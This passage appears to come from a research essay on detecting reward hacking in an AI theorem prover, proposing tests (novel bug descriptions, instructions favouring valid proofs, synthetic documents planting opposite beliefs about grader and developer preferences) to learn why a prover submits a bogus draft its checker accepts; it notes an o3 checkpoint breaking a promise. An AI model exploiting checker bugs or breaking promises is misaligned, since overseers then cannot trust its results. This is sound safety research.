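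If the prover keeps choosing the bogus draft when no reward follows, it isn't optimizing only for reward. It could be optimizing for the checker's verdict or repeating a habit from training. To tell which, the researchers could describe a bug of a kind the prover has never used. A prover that understands the description and is optimizing for acceptance has a reason to exploit the bug, while a habit of calling one particular tactic wouldn't help it do so.

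To rule out a misunderstanding of the task, the researchers should also tell the prover that they want a valid proof even if the checker rejects it. A prover that had misunderstood would switch to the valid draft, but so might one that seeks approval and takes the instruction as a clue about how the researchers will judge its proof.

The method of Højmark and colleagues could help show what the prover is following. One copy of the prover would learn from invented documents that the grader rewards whatever the kernel accepts, while the developers want only valid proofs. Another copy would learn the reverse. If the first copy submits the bogus draft, say, 60% of the time and the second 5%, the prover is following the grader. If the figures are swapped, it is following the developers. If both copies rarely submit the draft, the prover seems to aim for validity whatever anyone else prefers. If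 both often submit it, they are probably acting from habit or pursuing acceptance regardless of reward.

Finding no difference would be hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably, and models sometimes failed to recall the invented facts during a task. Researchers would first have to confirm that the prover recalls what it learned when it chooses a draft.

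They would also have to repeat the experiment as training continues. The early o3 checkpoint broke its promise at fairly similar rates under both beliefs, so a test at that stage would have done little to predict the later checkpoint's behavior.
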